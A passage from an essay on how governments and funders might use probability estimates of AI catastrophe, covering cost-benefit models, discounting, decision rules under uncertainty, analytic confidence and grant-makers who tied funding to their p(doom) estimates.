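The superforecasters' and the experts' estimates both justify the cheap policy, so their disagreement matters only for the expensive one. The graduates' estimate justifies neither. When the same kind of graduates answered in percentages, their median was 2%, which easily justifies the cheap policy and breaks even on the expensive one. A government that relied on these surveys could therefore reverse its policy because the answer format changed.

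The fraction of the risk that a policy removes, *f*, matters as much as the probability, *p*. If the cheap policy removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 1%, and the superforecasters' estimate would be too low to justify it. Nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes either, so *f* may be as much of a guess as *p*.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a fuller calculation for the United States. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. In the main version of the model, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best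 budget is 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations.

The best budget falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. With Jones's other assumptions, it reaches zero at a risk of about 0.24%, where even the first dollar would reduce the risk by too little to be worth spending. But the budget also falls to zero at a 1% risk if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, so doubt about safety research can lead to the same budget as a low estimate of the risk.

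To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Each simulation's best budget was calculated as if the government knew the true values, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average isn't quite a recommendation.

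Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its output while responding to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The comparison makes large spending on AI safety look less strange, but Jones adds that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

### When the stakes swamp the probability

The assumed loss of 50 years of output is a choice. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of every American would equal a loss of about 118 years of American output. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born could choose a far larger figure.

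| Loss, in years of world output | Risk needed if the policy costs 0.5% | Risk needed if the policy costs 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 100 million |

If the loss is 500 years of output, the superforecasters' 0.38% is high enough to justify both policies. If it is 100 million years, even the graduates' 1 in 30 million is high enough, so the decision doesn't depend on which of these estimates is right. The date of the catastrophe also matters. If it would happen in fifty years and officials discount future losses by 2% a year, a loss of 50 years of output counts as only about 19 years. The two policies then require risks of at least 0.27% and 5.4%, so the experts' 3% no longer justifies the expensive one.

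Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments that rely on enormous losses to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. By the same reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, preventing it should always come first, however unlikely it is. Economic models can give similar results without infinite stakes. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner examine a case in which the probability of extinction seems almost negligible even in the long run. In their model, a government that wanted the best for its people would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid extinction, particularly if it cared a lot about the future and expected AI to produce fast growth.

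Many people who worry about AI think the risk is well above 1%, so their case doesn't depend on such reasoning. Acting on small probabilities is also sometimes sensible. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking. But engineers can test the part and compare it with a better one. If 100 million years of output were at stake, a policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth a tenth of a year's output, and one that raised it by the same amount would do as much harm. Nobody can tell whether a real AI policy would lower or raise the risk by that amount.

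Shulman and Thornley object on more practical grounds to counting every possible future person. They think a government that did so would have to tax people heavily to pay for things like underground colonies that could rebuild civilization, and would lose most citizens' support. They suggest counting only what people alive today would pay to reduce their own risk of death, as governments already do for road safety.

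They apply this to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting by 7% a year, they put the benefit at $646 billion, so the package passes because its benefit exceeds its cost.

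Total risk doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects whether the 0.1-point reduction is plausible. Shulman and Thornley put the total at about 1.85% for the decade, so their package would remove about a twentieth of it. If the total were a tenth as large and the package still removed a twentieth, the benefit would be only about $65 billion, less than the package costs. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe in the coming decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

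### The risk under each available choice

A government choosing between two policies needs to know the risk under each. An overall p(doom) combines these risks, and it may be low only because the forecaster expects people to act, as in the earlier example of companies that slow down.

The person with the higher p(doom) may have less reason to support a policy. Suppose one forecaster expects a licensing law for AI companies to cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, and another expects it to cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. If a catastrophe would cost 50 years of output, the law is worth 5% of a year's output by the first forecaster's estimates and 25% by the second's. If the law costs 10% of a year's output, the first forecaster should oppose it and the second should support it.

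A government deciding whether to pass an AI law can compare the risk of catastrophe if it passes the law with the risk if it doesn't. It doesn't need to know what the risk would be without any safety work. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that probabilities are useless for AI because nobody can say what that risk would be. For climate change, researchers can at least describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. The reader is right that a world with better AI and no safety work is unrealistic, since AI companies always do some safety work because customers want products that do what they are told.

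Even that comparison can mislead if the question is poorly worded. Governments might pass a strict law mainly after a frightening accident, when the danger is already high. A forecaster could then correctly expect more risk in futures with the law than in futures without it, even if the law reduces the risk. Similarly, people who arrive at hospital by ambulance die more often than people who arrive by bus because they are sicker to begin with. A survey could avoid this by asking respondents to imagine that parliament decides by lottery whether to pass the law next month, and to estimate the risk in each case.

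### Probability and confidence

A single probability also doesn't show how well founded it is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) separate confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinions, and how much the estimate might change with further study.

Under standard decision theory, two bets with the same payoff and a 5% chance of winning are equally good, even if one probability comes from a thousand past cases and the other from a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the reliability of the evidence still matters in politics, because many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete evidence. Similarly, a jury should not convict someone merely because people like the defendant are usually guilty, even if that makes guilt very likely. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for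 justification.

President George W. Bush faced this difficulty in 2007, when Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA, briefed him about a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was sure the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but could report this only with "low confidence" because his agency could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy of striking first required an imminent threat. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States lost little by continuing to investigate. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

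President Obama's decision about Osama bin Laden shows why the chance of learning more matters. When officials told Obama in autumn 2010 that bin Laden might be living in Abbottabad, he asked them to collect more information. By spring 2011, they still had no proof, but they had run out of useful ways to look for it, and delay gave the people in the compound more time to leave. Obama then approved the raid, even though the evidence was weaker than it had been at al-Kibar.

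To test whether officials make these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three scenarios, such as a hostage rescue. They varied each kind of confidence and the chance that the intelligence was right, for example between 60% and 75%. Each change affected the officials' judgements. The prospect of learning more affected whether they wanted to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other judgement. The effect of reliable evidence on their support for action narrowly missed statistical significance.

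Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on weak evidence and vary too widely. Whether a government should wait for a better estimate depends partly on how much the delay would weaken its policy. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, which averages 5.05%, and the government is considering the expensive policy from earlier. If it acts now, its average net gain is 15.25% of a year's output. If it first finds out the true risk, it will act only when the risk is 10%, and its average gain rises to 20%. But if the delay makes the policy a quarter less effective, the average gain from waiting falls to 13.75%, and the government should act now.

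The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". It finds strong evidence for some dangers, such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The evidence for dangers that may come from future AI consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Governments can therefore wait for proof more safely with some AI risks than with others, depending on how much harm could happen in the meantime.

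### Ranges and policies that suit them

A range of estimates, such as 0.38% to 3%, can be enough to make some decisions. The cheap policy is justified at every figure in that range, so a government can adopt it without deciding whether superforecasters or experts are right. The expensive policy is justified only if the risk is above 2%, so that decision still depends on whose estimate is right.

A government that takes the range from 1 in 30 million to 3% seriously can compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. If it adopts the expensive policy and the risk is tiny, it wastes 10% of a year's output. If it rejects the policy and the risk is 3%, it misses a net gain of 5%, so rejecting it is the smaller mistake. For the cheap policy, the possible waste is 0.5% and the missed gain is 14.5%, so the government should adopt it.

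This method avoids choosing a single probability, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever holds the most extreme opinion. If the government extends the range to 10% to include Hubinger's estimate, rejecting the expensive policy could mean missing a net gain of 40%, which reverses the answer. Officials would still have to decide whose estimates are credible enough to include, which is close to the judgement they were trying to avoid.

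Narayanan and Kapoor propose a stricter test. Governments should adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better cybersecurity would pass, because it protects people from ordinary criminals as well as from dangerous AI. But the test doesn't count the benefit of preventing extinction. Fire insurance would fail a test like this, since it is a waste of money for anyone whose house can't burn down. The cheap policy would also fail if its only benefit were to reduce the risk from AI, although it offers large gains if the risk is 3%. A reader of the essay reasonably asked whether policies should also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

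Rules that help governments learn about AI do well under most of these methods. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) includes Narayanan and Kapoor among those who want stronger evidence before governments act. It argues that delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive. If only the companies can see how their systems behave, outsiders may never get the evidence they are supposed to wait for. Such rules are also relatively easy to reverse if the danger turns out to be small, while a company can't recall an open model once people have copied it.

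Narayanan and Kapoor now put more emphasis on how quickly AI is improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued against treating it like a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to get early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

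They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will limit the speed of its effects. They want governments to use many defences, of which alignment is only one, and to focus on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They accept that slowing things down can provide valuable time, but criticize people who want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake.

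This position fits their earlier preference for policies that work across a range of risks. The ability to contain an epidemic or restore power is useful whether the cause is AI, a criminal or a storm. Resilience helps less against a superintelligent system that could defeat every defence, so the strength of their case depends partly on how likely such a system is. Someone who puts that probability at 30% could support every policy they recommend and still think those policies are far from enough.

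### Funders that tied money to the estimate

At least two grant-makers have publicly tied their spending to a probability of AI catastrophe. When the Future Fund announced its 2022 prizes, Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if anyone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It said that finding a serious mistake in its views on AI would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

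Beckstead described the fund's figures as fair betting odds and as personal estimates that might not represent the whole team, not as measurements of the risk. The fund set the prize thresholds at 7% and 35%, the points where its thinking would change significantly. This suggests that it expected to make similar grants anywhere in that fivefold range and had little need for a precise estimate. Nobody found out whether a new estimate would have redirected the money, because FTX, the cryptocurrency company behind the fund, went bankrupt and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid.

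Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest on almost the same question, which drew 135 entries and offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that influenced its view. When it announced the winners, it wrote that it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants, and it gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament. So Open Philanthropy paid for evidence that could have lowered its estimate, including the superforecasters' low forecasts.

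These contests are better evidence that funders use their estimates than a p(doom) given in an interview would be, because the funders offered money to anyone who could change their minds. But a funder could still publish an estimate, pay people to criticize it and then make the same grants as before. The clearest proof that the number mattered would be a grant that a funder made with an estimate of 15% and would have refused with an estimate of 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument wouldn't apply to such a grant, since a private funder can act on a guess without forcing anyone else to accept it.
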